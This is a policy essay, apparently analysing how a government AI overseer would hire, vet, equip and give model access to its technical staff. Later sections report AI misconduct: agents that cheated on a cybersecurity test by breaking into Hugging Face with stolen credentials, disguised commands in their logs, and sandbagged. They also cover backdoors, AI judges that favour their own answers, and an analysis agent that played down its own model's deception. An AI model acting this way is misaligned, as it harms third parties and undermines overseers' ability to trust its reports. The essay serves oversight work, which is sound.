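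None of these findings provides an estimate for an AI overseer. The patent office's 12.6% to 17.6% comes from junior staff who decided many small cases, whereas an AI inspector would help decide a few very large ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), which covers senior officials, similarly concludes that no single rule would suit every agency and role. It traced 6,430 directors and executives of large American companies and found that 495 had come from government.

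### What American law restricts

Several federal rules bear on these risks. Sections 207 and 208 belong to the federal criminal code.

| Rule | What it restricts | Weakness for an AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208 | Working on a matter that would affect one's own finances, or those of a spouse, minor child or prospective employer | With one subject, an inspector who steps aside has little left to do |
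| Section 207, permanent restriction | Trying to influence the government, for someone else, on a specific matter one handled in office | Does not stop anyone taking the job |
| Section 207, one-year restriction | Former senior staff contacting their old agency to influence it | Depends on salary |
| One-year ban for bank examiners | Any paid work for a bank one supervised | Covers only banking |
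| NRC list of barred holdings | Certain staff and their close family owning shares in listed nuclear companies | A similar public list could reveal a secret project's suppliers |

The overseer could avoid the last problem by barring its staff from owning shares in any AI, chip or cloud-computing company, whether or not the company supplies the project. Sections 207 and 208 are written mainly for the executive branch, so Congress would have to write equivalent rules if it made the overseer part of the legislative branch, as GAO is.

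Section 208 normally requires recusal, which means staying out of the matter. It applies as soon as an employee starts negotiating for a job, so an inspector in talks with one of the project's contractors would have to stop reviewing work that affected that contractor. The official who appointed the employee can grant a waiver if the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's judgement. The overseer's ethics officer should have to agree to any waiver, and the project should have no say.

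The one-year restriction in section 207 does not cover behind-the-scenes advice. When Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement chief, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the SEC for a year but could still advise his colleagues, as POGO noted in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. For an overseer, advice would be the greater danger, because a former inspector who knew which hidden tests were planned could help the project prepare for them without contacting anyone at the overseer.

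The salary threshold is also easy to avoid. It is 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, or about $195,000 in 2025, and counts only basic pay. If the overseer paid its $200,000 supplement as salary, most of its specialists would be over the threshold. If it paid the supplement as a separate allowance, as UK AISI does, they might stay below the threshold and escape the restriction. A rule based on what a person worked on would prevent this, and wouldn't give anyone a reason to turn down a promotion.

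Section 207 has a bigger gap when the next employer is a government project, because it exempts people who speak on behalf of the United States. An inspector could resign, join the project as a federal employee and soon be asking former colleagues to approve its next training run. If a contractor employed the inspector instead, the limits on contact would apply, but the inspector could still take the job. To close these gaps, the overseer's statute would need to name the project, its contractors and its main suppliers.

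Presidents have imposed further limits through ethics pledges. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* compares those of 2009, 2017 and 2021. A pledge would be a weak safeguard here, because the president who can rewrite it would also be in charge of the project.

### A candidate with shares they cannot sell

A researcher might apply to the overseer in spring 2027 with $10 million of vested shares in Anthropic, which in this example supplies the project. After Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, non-founder staff will have been able to sell up to 45% of their holdings. If the share price doesn't change, the researcher can sell $4.5 million of shares and must keep the other $5.5 million.

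Federal employees who have to sell assets to remove a conflict of interest can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which lets them defer capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. If the shares cost the researcher almost nothing and the federal tax rate is 23.8%, the certificate would defer about $1.1 million in tax. The researcher must get it before selling, so a candidate who sold everything possible before joining to avoid a conflict would lose the benefit.

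The other $5.5 million is harder to deal with. It equals almost 14 years' pay at $395,000, so nobody could credibly call it insignificant. A blind trust would not help, because the researcher would know what was in it and the trustee couldn't sell the shares. Recusal would leave the researcher with almost no classified work if Anthropic's models were central to the project.

Waiting is probably the most practical solution. The researcher could start on unclassified work, such as developing tests on other companies' models, and sell the remaining shares when the restrictions end. A clearance takes five to six months on average, so the two delays would partly overlap. If the shares stayed locked longer, Congress could let a public fund buy them at an agreed price, though the company might have to approve the transfer and taxpayers could overpay. The researcher could also give the shares away,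 but few people would give up $5.5 million to take a government job.

### The removal of Collin Burns

A candidate's previous employer can also be a political problem. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its AI testing centre, then called CAISI, and replaced him within days.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. It also reports that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote in an August letter to the commerce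 secretary that Burns had been forced out four days into the job, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The timing makes the reported explanation plausible, but the department has not confirmed it. The accounts also differ on whether Burns had formally started.

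Neither explanation involves shares, a job offer or a favour to Anthropic, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from ordinary conflict-of-interest rules. An expert thinking of joining an overseer would have to consider whether the White House approved of their last employer, and whether it still would in a year. Only a few companies train frontier models, so banning one company's former staff could exclude a large share of the people with the right experience.

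Congress could reduce this risk by letting the overseer's head appoint the technical staff and by listing in the statute the conflicts that disqualify someone. Past employment alone should not be on the list. The head would still be exposed if the president could dismiss them at will.

### How strict the rules should be

Strict rules on the jobs staff can take after leaving protect public trust but make the work less attractive. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate from a model that abolishing the one-year federal restriction would increase recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. In a different version of the study, described in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, the estimated loss of recruits from tighter rules was 0.14%. If those estimates applied to an overseer, it could adopt strict rules and lose few recruits.

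These estimates may not apply here, because they average over many kinds of worker and the federal restriction limits contact with a former agency, not employment. Less reassuringly, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after states passed revolving-door laws. That result may not hold for engineers. The researchers also acknowledge, in a brief for the Cato Institute, that they did not measure whether the laws reduced the influence of private interests.

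Lucca and colleagues found that employees of bank regulators who had postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than others, against a typical stay of six years. About 88% of all recruits who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who started two decades later. The researchers warn that tighter rules could make it even harder to attract and keep talented staff unless something else about the job improves.

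A year away from the most advanced models is a serious professional setback for an AI specialist. But an inspector's inside knowledge of the overseer's tests would also go out of date quickly, so a fairly short ban on working for the project might be enough. A lifetime ban would do more for public trust, but if it halved the share of experts willing to become inspectors, the pool in the earlier illustration would shrink from 60 candidates to 30.

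A reasonable compromise would be a one-year ban on working for the project, its contractors or its main suppliers, with the overseer paying the person's salary for that year. At the NRC's recent rate of loss, six or seven of 80 specialists would leave each year. Paying all of them for the year would cost about $3 million annually, at $463,000 each for average pay and benefits plus the supplement. The actual cost would be lower because some would go to universities or to companies outside the ban. Those who took the paid year could do unclassified research to help them stay employable.

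De Chiara and Schwarz conclude that letting regulators take industry jobs on conditions tied to what they reported is usually more efficient than banning such moves. The overseer could, for example, waive the one-year wait before joining industry for inspectors whose recent reports had opposed the project's plans. But that would give inspectors who were eager to leave a reason to exaggerate the dangers, and the project's managers a reason to discount every critical report. A one-year ban for all inspectors would avoid both problems, although an inspector willing to wait could still be tempted to go easy on the project.

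## What compute and model access do the staff need?

The overseer's specialists need direct access to the project's models and training records, and enough computing power (compute) to run their own tests. Compute for 80 specialists might cost about $27 million a year, though that figure depends on assumed prices and workloads.

Access affects hiring because it determines what the job involves. An expert who cannot run tests can only read the project's safety case and ask questions about it. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, some of its evidence came from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and for that evidence it had to trust the company's account. A good researcher who worked only this way for years would lose touch with the field and probably leave. This is a guess, but UK AISI does attract people partly by offering early access to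 new models.

Access also makes scarce staff more productive, because they can find problems that they couldn't find by reading about a system. In March 2026 METR reported that one employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from black-box access, where testers see only a model's answers, to white-box access, where they can inspect and change its internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, source code and logs. The table applies these categories to an overseer's questions.

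| Access | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Does the model give dangerous help when someone asks? Do known jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) work? | Does it have abilities that the safeguards hide? Does it have a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off? |
| Versions with safeguards off | How much dangerous skill does the model show when it does not refuse? | Is it underperforming on purpose? |
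| Fine-tuning (extra training on the testers' own examples) | How capable could the model become if someone trained it for a harmful task? | Would it use that ability without being asked? |
| White-box access | Does its internal activity show signs of deception? Can testers bring out hidden behaviour by changing that activity? | How do the project's staff use the model, and do they follow their own rules? |
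| Training data and logs | What behaviour did training reward? What has the model already done inside the project? | What will the next model do? Did somebody leave an incident out of the records? |

In 2024, Stephen Casper and other researchers argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, restate the reasons. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so the results depend on which ones they think of, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors.

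A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a model responds to a certain prompt with a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. The number of attempts *n* that gives testers a 95% chance of seeing it at least once comes from

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n* = 0.95

and is about 30,000, for that one prompt. Testers who can see log-probabilities, the scores that show how likely the model was to choose each word, can calculate the chance of that answer directly. But they have to write the answer down first, so they still need sampling to find dangers they have not thought of.

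Testing a model with its safeguards off still counts as black-box access, because the tester sees only what the model writes. Testers who can also read the model's written reasoning can often tell whether it refused a task, failed on purpose, or lacked the ability. Fine-tuning the model gives a more reliable estimate of the most it could do. Charnock and colleagues say white-box methods can uncover dangerous abilities that prompts miss entirely, and they suggest white-box access when a decision to deploy a model depends on the results. If the overseer had a veto, every deployment decision would depend on the results.

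Some dangers arise before a model is finished, so even complete access to the final version would come too late to catch them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and sells such evaluations to companies, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is sound. The overseer would need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and records of how the project used those copies.

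Those records are too long for people to read unaided. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An overseer that wanted to read the project's logs thoroughly would therefore need both compute to run such agents and staff to check their output.

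The overseer would also need enough time for each evaluation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Testing ten checkpoints a year for 20 working days each would take 200 working days, which is most of the testers' working year.

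### What government institutes have

UK AISI has used Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, for research, including a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data (University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*). The machine has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The government plans to guarantee AISI dedicated computing time. Even with that time, AISI can test a company's newest model only if the company chooses to provide it.

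CAISI depends on companies in the same way. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Slides from NIST (2026) show that CAISI's agreements with developers give it access to models before and after release, and waive the usual terms of service so that its staff may try to break the safeguards. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre has stopped publishing its results, so outsiders now learn little from this work.

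According to CAISI's announcement, the May agreements also support testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. CAISI's task force on national security testing includes the NSA and the Energy Department. This testing is the closest precedent for what an overseer would do, but the announcement doesn't mention model weights or training logs, and classified testing can still be limited to black-box access.

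The NSA may come to have wider access than CAISSI. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The White House finalised a framework for voluntary testing that month but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what access companies have agreed to give.

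### What the companies give outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had begun giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consultancy. It pays Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These ties make Accenture a poor model for an independent overseer.

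OpenAI's version is narrower. In November it named METR, Apollo, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour) and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose well but broke its promise on access. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That equals two people working full-time for a year, compared with the 80 specialists assumed for the overseer.

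According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Apollo did win the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, and an overseer should have the same right. For example, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

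| Arrangement | What testers get | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's supercomputer time | Compute for its own research | The UK government |
| UK AISI's tests of company models | Early access, sometimes for less than a week | The company |
| CAISSI's agreements | Access before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Probably either side, as the agreements are voluntary |
| The NSA's part in voluntary testing | Unpublished | Probably the company |
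| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Employee-like access for METR | Anthropic |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Selected models and records, for weeks or months | OpenAI |

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) says the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and forgo their evaluations. An overseer would need a legal right of access, as the DNFSB has, and that right should cover compute as well as documents. Otherwise the project could provide a model without the compute to run it.

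### A compute budget for 80 specialists

The evaluators' work gives little idea of what such testing costs. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied it with access and tokens (the units of text by which companies measure and charge for model use). An overseer could hardly accept free tokens on terms set by the project, so it would need a budget.

A British funding call gives a rough yardstick for the amount of compute. UKRI, the national research funder, offered each project between 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU hours over six months, from a total of 8 million. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models.

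The budget below assumes ten rounds of testing a year, one for each doubling of effective compute in the earlier example. The other inputs are assumptions too.

| Use | Assumptions | GPU hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model as an agent | 3 versions of the model per round; 500 tasks each; 20 attempts per task; 8 GPU hours per attempt | 2.40 million |
| Fine-tuning | 10 training runs per round, each on 256 GPUs for 48 hours | 1.23 million |
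| Interpretability | 16 researchers with 16 GPUs each, all year | 2.24 million |
| Reading logs with AI agents | 64 GPUs, all year | 0.56 million |
| Building new tests | The other 64 specialists with 2 GPUs each, all year | 1.12 million |
| Reserve for incidents and repeated tests | 20% of the above | 1.51 million |
| **Total** | | **9.06 million** |

At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the total would cost about $27 million a year, or $340,000 per specialist. The overseer would use more GPU hours in a year than the whole British call offered. If its GPUs were in use 70% of the time, it would need about 1,500, just over a quarter of the number in Isambard-AI.

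Test length affects the cost most. If each attempt tied up eight GPUs for a day instead of an hour, the agent tests alone would take 57.6 million GPU hours and cost about $173 million. The overseer would have to make far fewer attempts and accept less certain results. Half the usage at $2 per GPU hour would cost only $9 million. Agents can now work on their own for many hours, so the budget is more likely to be too low than too high.

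A DNFSB-sized budget of $45 million, the $16 million pay supplement and $27 million of compute add up to $88 million a year. As a rough check, UK AISI, with about 90 technical staff, has a budget of £66 million, which is almost the same amount. The match is partly luck, because UK AISI can also use public supercomputers, but the estimate does not seem far out of line with what a real institute spends.

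Limiting the staff's compute to save money would be a false economy. A specialist would cost about $463,000 a year in pay and benefits, including the supplement, and most of that would be wasted if they spent half the year waiting for a machine. If the project spent $1 billion a year on computing, less than 3% of that would cover the overseer's whole compute bill.

### The project's machines or a separate cluster

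The overseer could run its tests in the project's data centre, or it could buy its own cluster of chips, put it in an approved secure building and take a copy of each model. The table's costs for the separate cluster assume $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking, and ten people to run it, but exclude the building.

| | The project's machines | A separate cleared cluster |
|---|---|---|
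| Secrecy of tests | The project's administrators could see the tests | Only the overseer's staff would see them |
| Tampering | The project could swap the model or alter results | The project could supply the wrong model, but could not alter results |
| Theft of weights | No additional copy to steal | A second copy in a second building |
| Cost | About $27 million a year | About $75 million to buy, then $5 million a year to run |
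| Delay | Short, once the project agrees | At least the 12 to 18 months that approval of a secure facility takes |

The separate cluster would cost about $24 million a year over four years, so price is not a strong reason to choose either option. Secrecy and the risk of theft are strong reasons, but they favor different options.

Tests lose their value if the people who train the model know them. The project's developers could train the next version on the test questions, perhaps without meaning to, and it would then pass without being any safer. NIST has begun to deal with this problem in its own tests by launching a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data it keeps sequestered (Executive Gov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has also been working since March with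 the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

The overseer may eventually be able to run secret tests on a machine that the project controls by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Charnock and colleagues think that enclaves and similar tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale, so an overseer starting work in 2027 should not plan on having them.

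The overseer can make it harder for the project to swap the model. When a training run ends, software the overseer controls computes a fingerprint of the weights file. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The software computes it again before each test, and at random times on the machines where the project's researchers use the model. If the fingerprints match, the tests are running on the same weights the researchers use. The instructions or safeguards could still differ, so the overseer would have to check those too.

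A mixed arrangement would avoid most of the drawbacks. The overseer would do all work that needs the weights, which takes 78% of the compute in the budget above, in its own section of the project's data centre, with its own administrators and locked equipment. It would build tests and read logs on its own cluster, with about 330 chips costing $16.5 million. Recruits waiting for clearance could start building tests on rented commercial machines, but the finished tests would have to move to classified systems before anyone used them on the project's models.

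### The security objection

The project's managers would object that testers with deep access could leak a great deal. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to a model's activations (the signals that pass through it as it works) and gradients (the signals that pass through it as it learns) could help someone reconstruct parts of it. A list of successful jailbreaks would be valuable to an enemy. A malicious tester could also use a version without safeguards to plan a cyber attack.

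The overseer might also be easier to attack than the project. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to get into a building that held a copy of the government's best model.

The project could reduce the risk of theft while still giving testers white-box access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any process they like on a model without copying its weights. The project could also limit how much data leaves the testers' section. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If the testers could send out only one gigabyte a day, they would need almost three years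 to smuggle out the model, but an ordinary report would easily fit within the limit.

Ordinary security rules would reduce the other risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, access only to what each task requires, and records of who opened which files. The overseer could require two people to be present whenever anyone used a version of the model without safeguards. Its staff would also hold security clearances, which most of the companies' outside evaluators presumably lack.

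The access records would show the project's managers exactly what the inspectors were looking for, so the overseer's security office should keep these records. A security service outside the project should be able to read them if it suspects a leak. With those arrangements, the project would have a strong case against a second full copy of its weights, but a weak one against white-box tests in its own data centre.

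## How long would it take to reach full strength?

An overseer that gained 30 cleared specialists a year would take about four years to build a technical staff of 80 if 15% of them left annually, and about six years if 30% left. These figures come from a simple model with assumed inputs, so they are not a forecast. The model is more useful for comparing ways to reach full strength sooner, and it suggests recruiting more people would usually save more time than clearing them faster.

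### The staffing model

Let *h* be the number of recruits who get their clearances and start classified work each year, *a* the yearly rate at which cleared staff leave, and *T* the clearance delay in years. Time, *t*, runs from the day the first recruits apply for clearance. Nobody can start classified work until *T* has passed. After that, the cleared staff, *S*, gains *h* people a year and loses *a* × *S*, which gives

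*S* = (*h*/*a*) × (1 − e^(−*a*(*t* − *T*)))

where e is a constant, about 2.718. Growth is fastest at the start, when there are few people to lose. It stops at *h*/*a* people, because departures then equal arrivals.

The target of 80 is the size of the DNFSB's technical staff, and 30 arrivals a year is a guess. The delay is 243 days, or 0.67 years, the average that ClearanceJobs reported for contractors' staff. Federal employees would probably wait about two months less. With 15% attrition, *h*/*a* is 200, and the staff reaches 80 when

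200 × (1 − e^(−0.15(*t* − 0.67))) = 80

which takes about 4.1 years. With 30% attrition the staff could never exceed 100, and it takes 6.0 years to reach 80. The table varies both assumptions and keeps the delay at 243 days.

| Cleared arrivals a year | Years to reach 80 at 7.5% attrition | At 15% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Never (levels off at 67) |
| 30 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
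| 60 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

An annual attrition rate of 15%, a little above the NRC's 12.4% in fiscal 2025, implies an average stay of nearly seven years. That may be optimistic for people AI companies are trying to hire. A rate of 30% implies just over three years.

Halving the clearance delay would bring every date in the table forward by four months. Halving attrition from 30% to 15% would save almost two years, but halving it again to 7.5% would save only about five months, so reducing attrition helps most when it is high. Raising arrivals from 30 to 40 a year would save a year at 15% attrition and more than two years at 30%.

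The model is optimistic because it counts recruits as fully useful on the day they get their clearances and leaves out the time needed to advertise posts and choose people. It also assumes that the overseer can find 30 people every year. At that rate, the whole pool of 60 candidates in the invented example at the start would run out after two years unless new people entered the field.

The clearance delay still costs something after the overseer reaches full strength. At 15% attrition, 12 of the 80 specialists leave each year. The average number of people waiting is the number who join the queue each year multiplied by the wait in years:

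12 × 0.67 ≈ 8

The overseer would need about 88 people on its payroll to keep 80 cleared people at work. The eight waiting for clearances would cost $3.7 million a year, at the earlier estimate of $463,000 each for pay, benefits and the supplement. If Congress capped the technical staff at 80, including those waiting, only about 73 could do classified work. At 30% attrition, 16 people would be waiting.

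### What changes during an eight-month wait

METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of task models complete 80% of the time has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included.

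If the trend holds, the length of the tasks that the best AI models can do will double about twice during a 243-day (eight-month) wait for clearance. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when a recruit applied, the best model on the recruit's first day of classified work might do four-hour tasks. UK AISI cautions that such trends rest on few models and are not predictions. Extending this one over the four years the overseer needs to reach full strength would be foolish.

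Tests can go out of date just as quickly. The longest task in the institute's main set of cyber tests takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. By the time a recruit hired to run a particular set of tests receives clearance, the newest model could pass all of them.

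### An uncleared wing

Recruits could start work while they waited for clearance if the overseer had a team that didn't need it. That team would develop tests and inspection methods on commercial models, and a smaller cleared group would use them on the project's models.

Letting people start early saves less time than one might expect. Even if clearances were instant, the overseer would need 3.4 years to reach 80 staff at 15% attrition. The larger benefit is that the wing could hire people who cannot get a clearance or do not want one. If the overseer found 20 cleared recruits a year and another 20 for the wing, each group would reach 40 people in about three years. Filling all 80 posts with 30 cleared recruits a year would take a year longer. This works only if half the jobs can be done without access to secrets.

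The wing's researchers could practise on models deliberately made untrustworthy. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 of these, each trained to have a hidden behaviour. Some confessed too readily when questioned, so they were trained further to resist. A team without access to secret information could use them to find out which of its methods work.

The main weakness is that the wing would get little feedback, because the results of its tests would be classified. If the project's models were well ahead of commercial ones, the wing would also have to write tests too hard for any model it could try them on. A few people with clearances could work in both groups and send the wing short approved messages, such as that a test was too easy. The project should not decide which messages are approved, because it could block the ones that would help the wing improve the tests that caused the project the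 most trouble.

### Fixed-term posts and secondees

Experts who would not make a career in government might join the overseer for a few years. The US Digital Service, which began bringing technologists into federal agencies in 2014, offered two-year tours that most people could renew for another two, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026).

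Waiting for a clearance takes up a large part of a short term. Someone on a two-year contract who waits 243 days has 16 months left for classified work. If everyone served a full term, the overseer would need 60 such recruits a year to keep 80 cleared people at work. With four-year terms, it would need 24 a year. The overseer could avoid some of this loss by starting each term on the day the clearance arrives.

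The US Tech Force shows how slowly even a favoured programme can fill its posts. Duffy (2025) reported in *US government launches ‘Tech Force’ to hire AI talent* that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wanted 1,000 people for two-year terms and hoped to place most of them by the end of March 2026. A later FedScoop article, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), reports Kupor's figure of 500.

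| Date | People at work in agencies |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Programme launched |
| May 2026 | 10, with about 200 hired |
| June 2026 | About 60 |
| November 2026 | About 500 |

Tech Force started slowly despite having many applicants. By April OPM had more than 700 vetted candidates, but its director was not sure that any had started work, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. OPM chose the candidates, but each agency had to make its own offers, find the money and bring people in. An Energy Department official complained that bringing people in took a long time. An overseer that did its own hiring would avoid the handover between agencies, but it would need people with much rarer skills.

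The older Presidential Management Fellows programme had a similar problem. In the decade before it closed, about half of its finalists never got a federal post, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Agencies had to pay the Office of Personnel Management $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow hiring may have led candidates to take other jobs.

Secondees from companies and universities would bring current knowledge, but a one-year secondee who arrived without a clearance would have only about four months left for classified work once cleared. Most secondees would be more useful in the uncleared wing. Those from a company that also supplied the project would have a conflict of interest. Tech Force's partner companies include OpenAI, xAI and Google's public-sector business, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*.

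University researchers are less likely to have that conflict, though few universities have secure rooms. Minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a federal advisory committee on industrial security, describe an arrangement that lets universities do secret and top-secret work on a service provider's systems. The researchers would still need clearances, and the project would probably refuse to put its model weights on an outside system.

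The overseer would gain more from secondees who came back. LawAI proposes letting former Tech Force members return to government without a new hiring competition for up to three years. Under a rule like this, a professor who had already served one term could help with a major incident at short notice, provided their clearance was still valid.

### Laboratory staff and a cleared reserve

National laboratories could lend the overseer staff who already hold clearances, giving it a working team in its first weeks. If people on loan always filled 20 of the 80 posts, the overseer's own staff would need to reach only 60. That would take 3.0 years at 15% attrition and 3.7 at 30%, compared with 4.1 and 6.0 without loans. The laboratories would have to keep sending replacements as loans ended, and might not want to lose their best AI researchers. If a national laboratory hosted the project, the overseer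 should borrow from a different one.

A reserve would consist of outside experts who already had clearances, such as academics who spent a few weeks a year on classified exercises and agreed to come when called. Eight reservists could cover the average number of posts left empty by 15% attrition, if they had the right skills.

The Energy Department currently bans clearing people merely to build a pool, which would rule this out. Congress could create an exception for named reservists with defined duties. The legal status they would need already exists at the Pentagon. It counts people who are eligible for classified access but do not currently have it, including some who have left their jobs, according to the Performance Accountability Council. No evidence shows how many AI experts would join such a reserve, or how many would come when asked. If half came, the overseer would need 40 reservists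 to get about 20.

### How far AI tools can replace experts

AI tools could reduce the number of specialists the overseer needs, but nobody has measured by how much. If tools made half of the work ten times faster and didn't speed up the rest, each specialist could do about 1.8 times as much, and 44 people could do the work of 80. In the model, the overseer would have 44 cleared people after 2.3 years at 15% attrition. Speeding up the first half of the work even more would barely help, because specialists would already spend nearly all their time on the other half.

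The split between those halves is uncertain. METR (2026) found that AI agents at leading companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling an adversary. They could probably write much of the code for an overseer's tests, but would be less reliable at working out how a model might cheat on those tests.

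The best evidence on log review comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the team had about 1,300 records of what OpenAI's agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long. If the records averaged two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 72 working years to read them all. With AI agents doing most of the reading, the team produced a detailed account after six days on site.

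The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, almost as much as a well-paid specialist would cost for a year. Four investigations of that size would use nearly all of the $1.7 million set aside for reading logs in the earlier compute budget. An overseer with its own chips might pay less, since the $400,000 reflects OpenAI's prices.

The agents also made mistakes that their users were slow to notice. One left out a large amount of data from a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. METR thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. A full inquiry that covered such causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

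The logs may be false. In more than 7% of the records, an agent had disguised the command it was running. These were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable model might hide its changes better. The overseer should therefore collect some records through systems that the project's models cannot alter.

AI tools may be particularly good at checking the overseer's own tests. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a test whose reference answer left out two data samples, though the person taking the test was not told to do so. All five AI models that checked it noticed this, but the human experts did not. In another case, the experts added a requirement that was arguably unnecessary. These are only individual examples, but they are a good reason to use both AI and human reviewers.

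### Using the project's models to review the project

The team investigating the Hugging Face attack relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The analysis agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action. METR found no clear case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have noticed one.

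Another reason for caution is that AI models used as judges can favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) asked models to rank answers to medical questions. In one of its main tests, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies which found that judges can also favour models from their own family, so using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem.

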